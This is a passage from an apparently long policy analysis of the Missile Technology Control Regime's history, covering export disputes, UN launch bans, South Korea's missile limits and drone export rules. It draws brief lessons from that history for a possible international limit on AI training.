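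India accelerated work on its own cryogenic engine. In the 1995–96 financial year, it put almost half of its $330 million space budget into the new launcher, which first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. The first launch with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in 2010, and a later one succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after the settlement. The difficulty of the technology surely caused some of the delay, but the refusal probably added years to India's work on an engine that its missile forces did not need.

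### Brazil and the decision to trust partners

Brazil had developed a series of sounding rockets and turned some of them into artillery rockets. It was also working on a small satellite launcher, the VLS. France considered helping in the late 1980s but gave up after strong American objections, according to Shearer's *Space Launch Vehicle Export Policy and The Struggle between National Security Policy* (1997). Brazil also asked the United States, the United Kingdom and France for the explosive devices that separate rocket stages, and none agreed. The Brazilian air force blamed the regime for delays to the launcher.

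Chow calculated that Brazil would lose money on space launchers even with foreign help. If it could license the main technologies and built both small and larger launchers, it would lose about $250 million in 1992 dollars. Without licences, it would need at least $1 billion more for development and would lose about $850 million. Missile exports could make the programme profitable, but only with foreign technology and only because the regime's partners had left the market. Chow called this an "undercutting" profit and thought no country deserved compensation for losing it.

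These figures contradicted the claim that export controls kept poor countries out of a lucrative business, but they were a weaker argument against building a launcher at all, because governments also want prestige and independence. Chow considered but dismissed those reasons, suggesting that a country could gain as much prestige by making satellites. Mahnken and Nolan thought economic analysis missed much of the appeal of space programmes. Brazil persisted with the VLS, which failed in flight in 1997 and 1999. In 2003 a rocket ignited on the launch pad and killed 21 people, and Brazil eventually abandoned the project.

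By then American policy had changed. In 1992 American companies applied for 14 licences to help Italy, Spain and Australia, all partners in the regime, build small launchers. The State Department argued that the countries were friendly and that access to launcher technology would reward membership. The Defense Department replied that launchers and missiles were technically almost the same and that approval would make it harder to refuse the next applicant. It also warned that the foreign rockets would compete with new American launch companies. After months of deadlock, President George H. W. Bush approved all 14 licences on his last night in office, 19 January 1993.

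The Clinton administration then considered sharing launcher technology more widely. In August 1993 the Los Angeles Times described a plan to supply countries with "legitimate space programs" if they accepted monitoring. Five senators from both parties, including the former astronaut John Glenn, urged the White House not to relax the controls. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) set out a compromise. The United States would not support new launchers in countries outside the regime or encourage them in member countries, but it would consider exports to members' peaceful space programmes case by case.

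Membership became a way to obtain technology, although the partners maintain that it does not entitle a country to any. Brazil kept its launcher programme when it joined in October 1995, while South Africa gave up its own before joining.

India joined the regime in 2016, after Italy held up its application over India's arrest of two Italian servicemen. In December 2025, Business Today's *Game changer for ISRO* reported that Russia was transferring the technology for the RD-191M, an engine with about two and a half times the thrust of India's existing Vikas engine. The RD-191M burns kerosene and liquid oxygen, the combination that powered the Atlas missile. The deal resembles the one the United States blocked in 1993, except that Russia and India are now both members of the regime.

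None of the three countries that received American licences in 1993 has turned a launcher into a missile. This is only modest evidence in favour of trust, because they were American allies with little reason to want long-range missiles. The policy looks worse in India's case, because other governments began to trust India with launcher technology after it had built the missiles that the controls were supposed to prevent.

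### The United Nations and satellite launches

For North Korea and Iran, the UN Security Council went beyond export controls and dealt with the launches themselves. Both countries had developed space launchers from missiles, rather than missiles from space launchers.

In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered North Korea to suspend all activities related to its ballistic missile programme. In April 2009 North Korea launched what it called a communications satellite, claiming the right of every state to explore space peacefully. That June, after a nuclear test, the Council closed the loophole for satellite launches with Resolution 1874, which forbade "any launch using ballistic missile technology", whatever its purpose. Any practical satellite launcher uses such technology, so the resolution in effect banned North Korea from launching satellites.

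In February 2012 North Korea promised the United States a moratorium on long-range missile launches, and within weeks it announced a satellite launch. The two governments disagreed about whether the promise covered satellite launches, and the deal collapsed. *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Development* (Thielmann 2012) compares the launch, which failed on 13 April, with India's successful test of the Agni-5 six days later. The UN Security Council condemned North Korea for trying to orbit a satellite. India had openly tested a nuclear-capable missile, but it was not subject to a resolution like those on North Korea.

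Iran first put a satellite into orbit from its own territory in February 2009. In Resolution 1929 of June 2010, the UN Security Council prohibited Iranian activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches that used the same technology. After the nuclear agreement of 2015, the Council replaced this ban with Resolution 2231, which asked Iran to refrain from activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons. Iran said that it had designed no such missiles and continued its launches. France, Germany and the United Kingdom responded by citing the regime's Category I limits as evidence of what the rockets could do. The request expired in October 2023. In September 2025 the three European governments used a procedure in the 2015 agreement to restore the earlier resolutions, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the move.

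These resolutions are a closer precedent for a limit on AI training than the regime's export rules, because they restrict what a state does on its own territory. They also show how hard such a restriction is to enforce. North Korea orbited its first satellite in December 2012 and tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, and Iran has launched satellites repeatedly. Under the Council's wording, however, a government could not defend a launch simply because it carried a satellite.

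### Launches instead of launchers

A country that buys a launch from a foreign company gets its satellite into orbit without learning how to build the rocket. Chow's proposal relied on this, and there was plenty of launch capacity in the early 1990s. Mahnken and Nolan suggested an international agency that would sell launches to countries that pledged not to build launchers. In 2006 Speier recommended that the United States make launches cheaper for India and welcome Indian scientists into American space research, but give no help with India's rockets.

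Most countries that operate satellites have never built a launcher, so buying launches meets the ordinary need for communications or weather data. Offering launches has been much less effective at persuading determined governments to stop developing their own launchers. The Soviet Union launched India's first two satellites, and European and American rockets carried others, while India continued to develop its own rockets. During the cryogenic dispute, Russia offered to launch Indian satellites at reduced rates instead of transferring the technology. India refused, according to India Environment Portal's *Indian officials optimistic*. Russia launched Iran's first satellite in 2005, four years before Iran launched one itself.

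Part of the explanation is that a supplier can stop selling. The American sanctions of 1992 covered parts for India's satellites as well as its rockets, and ISRO depended on American components for its communications and Earth-observation satellites. Having just lost access to satellite parts because of a dispute over a rocket engine, India had good reason not to rely on foreign launches. A credible offer of launches would have needed a guarantee that political disputes would not interrupt them, and no supplier gave one.

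A country may refuse a cheap launch because it wants independence or prestige, so refusal does not prove that it wants missiles. John Pike and Eric Stambler, also writing in the Hayes collection, argued that states would give up their own launchers only if they could share in the prestige of space exploration.

AI companies sell a comparable service when they let customers use a model over the internet without handing over its weights. Under a training limit, states could keep such access to existing models. But the political bargain would differ, because launch providers went on building better rockets for themselves, while a training limit would also stop the leading AI developers from training larger models.

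### The complaint of a technology cartel

Developing countries have long described the regime as a cartel that protects its members' industries and arsenals. In May 1992 S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asked what right the Americans had to say that "they will have missiles and nobody else will", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* reported. The Indian government called the regime discriminatory and said it held back economic development, according to Ozga. Kalam went further in 1999, when he said he wanted to "devalue missiles by selling the technology to many nations", as quoted by Speier. India did not adopt this as policy, but the remark shows how resentment of export controls can encourage new suppliers.

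The partners reply that their rules favour nobody. The Guidelines give partners no preferential treatment, as Brockmann and colleagues explain, and the partners publish their control list for any state to use. Criticism eased after 2004, when the Security Council made effective export controls a duty for every state rather than the practice of a select group. It returned after the General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2021, sponsored by China, asserting that such controls unduly restrict peaceful uses of technology.

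The evidence on commercial motives is mixed. Chow's figures suggest that the controls saved Brazil from losses rather than denying it profits. However, American officials discussed competition with their own launch companies, as the argument over the 14 licences shows, and they used access to the American launch market to change Russia's mind. Neither fact proves that the United States opposed the Indian sale for commercial reasons, but both made the accusation easier to believe.

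The charge of unequal treatment is harder to answer. In May 1992 the United States punished India for buying a launcher engine, and eight months later it approved launcher exports to Italy, Spain and Australia. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) finds that members trade among themselves and seek exemptions for favoured countries, practices that outsiders cite against the regime's legitimacy. The United States had security reasons for its decisions, since India had tested the Agni and the three allies had no comparable programme. But it was judging the buyers rather than the rockets, so a country it rejected could not win approval by offering better safeguards or a more peaceful design.

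## Missile programmes ended or capped, 1990 to 2021

Export controls do not prohibit a state from building its own missiles. A few states, however, gave up their missiles or accepted a limit on their range. Such commitments restricted what a government did at home, as the Security Council's resolutions on North Korea and Iran did, but these governments agreed to the restrictions. In most cases the United States negotiated the terms and used the regime's range and payload figures to define what the other state had to give up.

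### Argentina, South Africa and Libya

Argentina's Condor II rocket had a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina called it a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence concluded that the project would eventually provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Bowen writes that West European companies supplied many of the parts and much of the expertise, and that some of these companies were in countries that had just founded the regime. At their first policy meeting, in Rome that September, the regime's partners stressed the need to restrain the project. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their export controls and told Argentina that it would lose money on a launcher.

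Argentina announced the end of Condor II in 1990. Bowen gives most of the credit to the partners' embargo and American diplomacy, but Argentina also had a new president, Carlos Menem, who wanted better relations with Washington and London. His government later shipped components of the missile to Spain, and from there they went to the United States for destruction. The shipments were better evidence than a promise, although foreign governments still had to trust that Argentina had handed over everything important. Argentina joined the regime in 1993.

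Egypt and Iraq, Argentina's partners in the Condor II missile project, left for their own reasons. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, who advised two United Nations panels on missiles, discusses these reasons in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid and had made peace with Israel. Iraq left to concentrate on its own missiles, which it took a war and years of UN inspections to eliminate.

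South Africa had developed a ballistic missile with Israeli help, along with a closely related satellite launcher. The United States imposed two years of sanctions on Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, for receiving rocket technology from Israel. It also threatened Israeli companies with sanctions and the loss of American defence business, and Israel ended the collaboration. American officials argued that a South African launcher could not compete with the rockets already on the market.

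The South African government gave the same economic reason when it ended the launcher programme, in 1993 according to Bowen and in 1994 according to Spector. It also hoped to dispel suspicions about its missiles and to gain better access to sensitive technology by joining the regime. By then South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and was ending apartheid, so the missile had lost much of its purpose. The regime had no inspectors, so other governments had to satisfy themselves through their own dealings with South Africa that the programme was over.

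On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom, Libya renounced nuclear and chemical weapons and promised to eliminate missiles that exceeded the regime's limits. These included Soviet-made Scud-Bs and a handful of longer-range Scud-Cs from North Korea. Libya wanted an end to American sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq that March had shown what might happen to a government that Washington suspected of hiding such weapons.

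American and British experts visited Libyan sites, and in early 2004 the United States shipped out the Scud-Cs, Libya's most capable missiles. It lifted most of its economic sanctions the same year. The Scud-Bs stayed behind, and Libya had less reason to hurry with them once it had received most of what it wanted. Spector reports that Libya's promise was fully carried out only after Muammar Qaddafi's government fell in 2011.

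Spector points out that a state can give up missiles more easily once it has renounced the warheads they were built to carry. This helped in South Africa and Libya. A limit on AI training would have no such advantage, because governments and companies would still want the medical, commercial and military benefits they expect from larger models.

### Why Ukraine kept its missiles

In 1993 the Clinton administration worried that some governments were joining the regime to obtain better missile technology. Tightening the rules on trade between partners would have required agreement from more than two dozen governments. Bertsch and Zaborsky explain in *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* that the United States instead set its own condition for entry, which it could do because any partner can block a new member. Applicants other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states had to abandon their offensive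 ballistic missiles.

The condition worked well with applicants that had little to lose. Hungary and Turkey had no missile programmes of concern. The launchers that Argentina and South Africa gave up were at an early stage, and neither government considered them a heavy loss.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, about 130 Scud-Bs and the Yuzhmash factory, the largest Soviet producer of intercontinental missiles. After renouncing nuclear weapons, it agreed to destroy the intercontinental missiles, and in 1994 it promised to follow the regime's export rules. But it refused to give up the Scuds or the right to build new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km. Another treaty set 500 km as the upper limit for its ground-launched missiles.

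Ukrainian officials argued that the regime was an export arrangement and had nothing to do with disarmament. They said the American condition was discriminatory because it did not apply to every member, and that the other partners did not support it. They also thought Ukraine might need the missiles, which its armed forces believed could carry conventional warheads accurately enough to deter an attacker more cheaply than tanks and aircraft. They feared for the industry too. Yuzhmash had cut its workforce from 52,000 to 34,000 in about five years, and Leonid Kuchma, the president, had run the factory for about a decade.

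In March 1998, the United States conceded that Ukraine could keep its Scuds until the end of their service lives and did not have to rule out building short-range missiles later, according to *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* (Diamond, 1998). On the same day, Ukraine promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, which cost it a $45 million contract for a power-station turbine. Kuchma expected Ukraine to earn much more from launching foreign satellites, at $40 million or more per contract.

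Sidhu thinks Ukraine's admission lowered the standard for entry and went against the spirit of the regime. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, defends such bargains in general, arguing that the regime could not have expanded without them. That argument is reasonable for an export control arrangement, since a partner with a few old Scuds can still refuse to sell missiles. It would be much weaker for a training limit, because a country that joined on the condition that it could continue its largest training runs would not be limiting anything important. The countries with the largest AI industries would also be best placed to demand such an exemption.

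### South Korea's limits on its own missiles

For 42 years, South Korea accepted numerical limits on the ballistic missiles it could develop, under a bilateral understanding with the United States that predated the regime by eight years. Of all the cases connected with the regime, this one most resembles a limit on AI training.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
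| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American alarm at South Korea's missile and nuclear plans |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | North Korean missiles and South Korea's entry into the regime |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges | North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | Continued North Korean progress and pressure from Seoul |

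Between 1972 and 1978, President Park Chung Hee tried to obtain both a nuclear weapon and a missile to carry it, according to Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. South Korean engineers turned a copy of the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, into a ballistic missile called the Baekgom, which they first tested successfully in September 1978. The United States then demanded in a letter that South Korea stop, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?*, and the South Korean defence minister promised in reply to stay within a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg.

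In return, South Korea gained access to American components and technology for its permitted missiles. American officials regarded 180 km as the longest range the country needed for its defence. The Baekgom never entered service. The later Hyunmoo-1, also based on the Nike Hercules, had a range of 180 km.

By the 1990s South Korea wanted to end the arrangement. North Korea was building missiles that could reach anywhere in the South, and South Korean officials complained that the limits were also holding back their civilian rockets. The United States worried about how China, Japan and North Korea would react to longer-range South Korean missiles.

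Accounts differ on when the limit rose to 300 km. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) gives 1997, while the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) gives 2001 and links the change to South Korea's entry into the regime. Bowen's article, published in autumn 1997, may explain the difference. It reports that a South Korean official was already describing a "broad consensus" on 300 km, but that Seoul had not accepted an American demand for complete transparency about its missile programme. The formal revision came in January 2001, and South Korea joined the regime that March.

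The new limit matched the regime's Category I threshold. South Korea's next ballistic missile, the Hyunmoo-2, had a range of 300 km, according to the International Crisis Group. South Korea had now twice built a missile with exactly the maximum range allowed. This suggests that the limit constrained its engineers, and that South Korea had not simply promised to forgo missiles it did not want.

In 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank after what Seoul concluded was a North Korean torpedo attack, and North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island. The Korea Economic Institute's *Domestic Goals Override Foreign Policy Headwinds* links these attacks to the 2012 revision, which allowed 500 kg over 800 km and heavier payloads over shorter distances. An 800 km missile fired from around Pusan, on the south coast, could reach almost all of North Korea. Such a missile is well inside Category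 I, but building it did not breach the regime's export rules.

In 2017 North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and carried out its sixth nuclear test, and the United States agreed to remove the payload limit on South Korea's missiles. South Korea's plans for a war with the North included striking missile sites before they could fire and retaliating massively if attacked. Heavier warheads would help with both, since many of the targets were underground. A further revision in 2020 allowed South Korea to use solid fuel in its space launchers.

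Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden ended the remaining limits on South Korea's missiles on 21 May 2021. Moon called this a "symbolic and substantive" sign of the alliance's strength, according to The Nation Thailand's *S. Korea, US agree to end missile guidelines*. Alberque and Wright attribute the American decision to political pressure from Seoul as the North Korean threat grew.

The limits lasted so long largely because South Korea depended on the United States. American troops helped defend the country, and American companies supplied parts for its missiles. The United States also sold it the ATACMS missile, one version of which could carry a 160 kg warhead 300 km. No government has comparable influence over both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a limit on AI training.

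South Korea also developed cruise missiles, which the range limits on ballistic missiles did not cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Korea Missile Overview* estimates that some could fly up to 1,500 km, almost twice the range allowed for the country's ballistic missiles after 2012. AI developers under a training limit could likewise turn to inference and to any post-training that the limit did not count.

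North Korea had accepted no missile limits, and its advances strengthened South Korea's case for nearly every relaxation of its own. An AI training limit that left out one capable rival would come under the same pressure. That pressure could build faster, because new AI models appear several times a year, while the first two South Korean limits lasted 22 and 11 years.

### How much the regime achieved

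Supporters of the regime can cite many programmes that ended or shrank. Besides the cases above, Spector lists Taiwan, which abandoned a satellite launcher in 1990, and Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, which eliminated Category I missiles. Karp estimates that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s. By 2012 he counted four: India, Iran, North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

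The regime's admirers and critics largely agree on what else helped end or cap these programmes. Spector acknowledges that outside events such as changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union helped in virtually every case. Karp gives much of the credit to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. Sidhu argues that domestic politics and safer surroundings mattered at least as much as the technology embargo in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. The East European countries gave up ageing missiles when they hoped to join NATO and the European Union.

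South Korea's place on Spector's list is questionable because the 2001 agreement, which kept the country's offensive missiles below 300 km, relaxed a stricter limit that had applied since 1979. Spector counts the agreement as a success for diplomacy based on the regime's standards. The new figure did come from the regime, which made the increase easier to defend because Seoul could say it was adopting an international standard.

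Condor II is better evidence for the regime. It depended on European suppliers, several of them in partner countries, and ended after those governments came under pressure to control their companies. A paper published by the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States says the costs imposed by export controls were at least part of the reason. The paper also draws on conversations with officials involved in missile programmes in China, India, Russia and Ukraine, who said controls had delayed or blocked their access to technology, or made it more expensive. These officials knew their programmes well, but they may have found it convenient to blame foreign controls for delays.

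American pressure is harder to separate from the regime. The sanctions on Armscor came from American law, and the aid to Egypt came from the American budget. Washington could have used both without the regime, as it had done with South Korea in 1979. But pressure on Argentina would have achieved less if a German or Italian company could still have supplied it legally. The regime gave the United States a reason to ask its allies for the same restraint and gave states such as South Africa a group they wanted to join. Alberque and Wright conclude that the regime can raise the cost of a missile programme but cannot stop a determined state unless its members add other rewards or punishments.

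Lists of successes leave out the countries that continued their missile programmes. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry studied both kinds of country in his book *Containing Missile Proliferation*. He compares four groups: Argentina, Brazil and South Africa; South Korea, Taiwan and the Arab states; Israel, India and Pakistan; and North Korea and Iran. A main conclusion, as he summarised it in the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005), was that technology controls can delay the programmes they target, but "such regimes are undermined over time". He thought North Korea and Iran had already advanced too far for such controls to stop them.

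An earlier article, *Beyond the MTCR* (Mistry 2003), similarly argues that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent their eventual development. Mistry proposed adding help with space launches, regional missile-free zones, bans on intermediate-range missiles and on flight tests, and verification. Most of these measures would have restricted what states did at home or given them a reason to accept restrictions.

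Statistical work suggests that the regime had a real but limited effect. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to study when states acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose, though not linearly, as more of a country's neighbours had them. International norms associated with the regime lowered the probability, but not enough to offset a state's decision to arm itself against neighbours that already had missiles. This matches South Korea's experience. Barkley also found that anti-aircraft missiles made proliferation more likely, because ballistic missiles can get through defences that stop aircraft.

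The regime existed for only about ten of the 31 years in Barkley's data, and the Cold War ended during those ten years, so it is hard to tell how much of any decline came from the regime rather than from a safer world. The finding about neighbours is more secure because it rests on differences between countries as well as changes over time.

Knox (2017) listed every ballistic missile that countries possessed in May 2017 and traced how the weapons had spread. He concluded that the regime had slowed their spread and limited new missile powers to fairly basic types. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts credit the regime with keeping countries from advancing beyond Scud technology. But this record does not show how far missiles would have spread without the regime. Falling demand would produce a similar pattern, and the arms-control analyst Joshua Pollack, cited by Karp,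 thought it was the main reason North Korea's missile exports had dropped since the early 1990s.

The most plausible reading is that the regime delayed missile programmes, and that how much the delay achieved depended on politics. In Argentina and South Africa, new governments with different priorities took power or existing ones changed course before the engineers had finished, and the programmes ended. The same family ruled North Korea throughout, and the country used the time to solve its technical problems. By 2017 it was testing missiles that could reach the United States.

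## Outside suppliers and members' own exceptions, 1988 to 2026

Export controls can delay a missile programme only while the buyer has no other supplier. In March 1988, less than a year after the founders announced the regime, news broke that Saudi Arabia had secretly bought several dozen Chinese missiles with a range of more than 2,500 km. China was not a member and had not promised to follow the regime's rules. The United States spent the next decade trying to get that promise through sanctions and bargains. Later, as more outside suppliers entered the market, it began to loosen its own rules so that American companies could compete.

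### China and the M-11

The longest American dispute with China concerned a much smaller missile, the M-11, which Pakistan arranged to buy in the late 1980s. China advertised it as carrying 800 kg over about 280 km, which was below the 300 km limit. American officials applied the trade-off rule and concluded that it would fly well past 300 km with a 500 kg payload, which put it in Category I.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile transfers to Pakistan. It lifted them in early 1992, after China promised to follow the Guidelines, but the two governments had not agreed on how to measure a missile. In August 1993 the United States found that China had shipped M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions on Chinese organisations and Pakistan's defence ministry. China denied breaking its promise.

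The finding covered only components. American law prescribed heavier penalties for selling complete missiles, but the State Department did not consider the evidence of such a sale strong enough to justify them. American intelligence analysts nevertheless believed that Pakistan had received some complete missiles. Even the lighter penalties held up exports of American satellites that China was due to launch, and the satellite manufacturers lobbied against them.

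In a joint statement on 4 October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles with the "inherent capability" to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions. The statement settled that a missile would be judged by its potential, whatever payload the seller advertised. China had in effect accepted the trade-off rule, but only for complete missiles, and Chinese companies continued to supply parts and technology.

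In November 2000 China went further and promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the regime's range and payload figures. In return the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers, including Category I items that it now said Pakistan had received. China published an export control list in August 2002 that closely matched the regime's. As Spector recounts, the exports continued. The United States sanctioned the arms company China North Industries in 2003 for supplying Iran, and it was still sanctioning Chinese firms over North Korea's weapons programmes in 2017. American officials hesitated to call this deliberate policy and said China lacked the means to police so many exporters.

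Spector also lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer the M-11 and the M-9 to Pakistan among the regime's successes. The claim is hard to sustain for the M-11, given what the United States concluded in 2000. It is stronger for the M-9, which has a range of about 600 km, because there is no good public evidence that China delivered complete missiles.

China's record of enforcement has kept it out of the regime. It applied in 2004 with Russian support, and Brockmann and colleagues report that several partners, including the United States, opposed it. India has also been able to block China since joining in 2016, when China was helping to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, the largest supplier outside the regime, therefore follows its own interpretation of rules it has no vote on. The M-11 dispute shows why a training limit should specify how to count as well as set a figure.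 The United States and China agreed on the figures in a promise but argued over it for more than two years because they had not settled how to count.

### North Korea and Iran as suppliers

North Korea made no such promises to the regime. Sokolski (2002), in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*, called the country the world's leading proliferator, with customers for its Scuds and Scud derivatives in Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. He thought North Korean designers probably received data from the customers' flight tests, so each sale could help improve the next missile. He also expected that stricter enforcement among the partners would only raise the profits of suppliers outside the regime. Chow had made a similar point about space launchers.

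The partners had little legal power to stop this trade. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and the United States let the ship go because no law forbade the sale. The Security Council did not ban North Korea from exporting missiles until 2006.

Iran bought Scuds during its war with Iraq in the 1980s and learned to build its own missiles with North Korean help. By 2020 it was supplying missile technology to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, according to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). Christopher Ford was then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation. Spector observes that Iran and North Korea also helped each other in secret, largely beyond the reach of export controls.

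Some of the help Iran received came from inside the regime. Russia joined in 1995, and Sokolski writes that it then let its missile experts travel to Iran, India and China. The Clinton administration sanctioned several Russian organisations for training Iranian rocket technicians. The regime's rules cover know-how as well as hardware, but Sokolski found that few partners controlled their own missile experts' travel.

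After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia, a regime partner, began buying weapons from Iran and North Korea, two of the countries that the regime had tried hardest to contain. Iran sent Russia Shahed attack drones and helped it set up a factory to make more. At the end of 2023, Russia began firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine.

Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had recently worked on the US National Security Council staff, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that Russia circumvented the Guidelines to get the Iranian drones. This is imprecise because the Guidelines restrict a partner's exports, not its purchases. Russia's purchases from North Korea did violate Security Council resolutions that Russia had voted for. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored compliance.

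Partners have also been among the main exporters. Brockmann and colleagues count 13 states that exported newly made missiles with ranges above 280 km between 1987 and 2021, eight of which belong to the regime. Many of those sales went to allies or fell below the payload limit, so the eight partners did not necessarily break the rules. Still, what partners allow themselves to sell matters as much as what outsiders sell.

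### Partners' sales at and over the limit

The regime allowed exceptions from the start. CSIS notes that the Guidelines let partners continue cooperation under earlier treaties, such as the American supply of Trident missiles to the United Kingdom. Sales to countries outside the regime caused more trouble.

In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of the air-launched cruise missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow. The warhead weighs about 450 kg, and the manufacturer gave the range only as more than 250 km. The United States considered the missile Category I and objected to the sale. Britain and France argued that the sale was consistent with the Guidelines and went ahead.

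Their position was easier to defend because the partners had not yet agreed how to measure the range of a cruise missile. The warhead was so close to 500 kg that the missile's classification also depended on what else counted as payload. Even if the missile was in Category I, the Guidelines left the decision to the exporting governments. Two of the regime's founders could therefore decide that this export was one of the rare occasions the Guidelines allowed. No other partner could stop them, and later exporters could cite their example.

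Russia instead designed an export missile to fit the rules. The Iskander-M, which Russia's own army uses, can fly about 500 km. The export version, the Iskander-E, has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both limits. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia developed with India, originally had a range of 290 km and a warhead of 200 to 300 kg. Its light warhead kept it out of Category I, and its short range also kept it out of the Category II entry for complete missiles, which starts at 300 km whatever the payload. After India joined the regime, the two countries extended the range to more than 400 km.

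These missiles are evidence that the limits had an effect, because foreign buyers got weapons with a shorter range than Russia's own. Under the annex, governments must ignore operating restrictions when they calculate range, so an export missile that carried the same fuel as the domestic one and differed only in its software would have to count at its full range. This is hard for anyone else to check, because the exporter is usually the only government that knows how the two versions differ.

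The limits have also applied to weapons that few people would call a nuclear threat. Israel's Arrow interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, are large enough that someone could in principle convert them into offensive missiles. CSIS reports that the State Department opposed the sale of the Arrow 3 to Germany for years before relenting.

Partners have objected less when the buyer was a close ally. In 2021 the United States decided to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg more than 1,000 km. Brockmann and colleagues found that China criticised the wider defence agreement but that no partner publicly questioned the sale. The United States had explained its reasoning privately to the other partners. Both countries belong to the regime, so the sale spread Category I missiles to another country without creating an obvious risk of nuclear use.

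### Why slow drones counted as missiles

Drones led to a broader dispute because the United States wanted to exempt a whole class of aircraft. The founders had put reconnaissance and target drones in Category I in 1987, reasoning that a large enough drone could carry a nuclear weapon on a one-way flight. They set no minimum speed, so slow drones were covered too.

Surveillance drones later came to exceed the regime's range and payload limits. To watch an area for a day at a time, a drone needs long wings, an efficient engine and a lot of fuel, which also give it a long range. It needs a large payload to carry radar, cameras and sometimes weapons. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, well beyond both limits, but it cruises at only about 370 km/h, so a country with modern air defences could shoot it down fairly easily. An F-16 fighter can carry more and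 fly much faster, but the regime exempts it because it has a pilot.

| Weapon | Approximate range | Approximate payload | Place in the regime's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-11 (China) | 280 km | 800 kg | Category I under the trade-off rule |
| Iskander-E (Russia) | 280 km | 480 kg | Below the limits for complete missiles |
| KN-23 (North Korea, used by Russia) | Over 600 km | 500 kg | Category I |
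| Shahed-136 (Iran, used by Russia) | Over 1,000 km | 50 kg | Category II |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey, used by Ukraine) | Over 300 km | 150 kg | Category II |
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,850 km | 1,700 kg | Category I |

The Shahed has done far more damage in Ukraine than any Reaper, yet the regime restricts it less because its warhead is small. Range and payload still identify weapons that could carry a crude nuclear bomb, but they are a poor guide to which weapons matter in a conventional war.

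Experts disagreed about how dangerous large drones were. According to the Congressional Research Service, RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that states would turn them into cruise missiles. Other observers worried that a hostile government or a terrorist group could use one to spread chemical or biological agents, which does not require much speed.

American companies were also losing sales. By 2018 the United States had exported Category I drones only to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime. Kari Bingen, speaking in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), named China, Turkey and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, so some of the competition came from within it. Much of the competition came from smaller drones that were never in Category I.

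### From a proposal to a national policy, 2017 to 2020

The United States first tried to change the regime's rules by agreement. It presented a paper on drones at the 2017 plenary and a detailed proposal at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018. Under the proposal, partners would treat drones with a maximum speed below a set figure, later given as 800 km/h, as Category II items. Cruise missiles would stay in Category I at any speed, and the ban on exporting factories would remain. The annex neither defined a cruise missile nor gave a method for measuring a drone's speed, so the proposal had to do both.

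Ford says that American diplomats argued for the change at five meetings of technical experts, two policy meetings and two plenaries, and in many bilateral talks. They repeatedly revised the text to meet objections. Many partners supported the change, but a single objection was enough to block it. Ford blames stalling by some governments and alludes to a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist". Brockmann and colleagues name Russia as the main opponent.

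On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the change to its own exports. According to Common Dreams, the policy covered the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk, a jet-powered surveillance drone. Ford defended it as an interpretation of the existing rules. He argued that a government can overcome a presumption of denial with good reasons, much as a prosecutor can overcome the presumption of innocence, and that partners had wrongly come to treat it as a ban. In his account, the United States was now saying openly when it would consider the presumption overcome.

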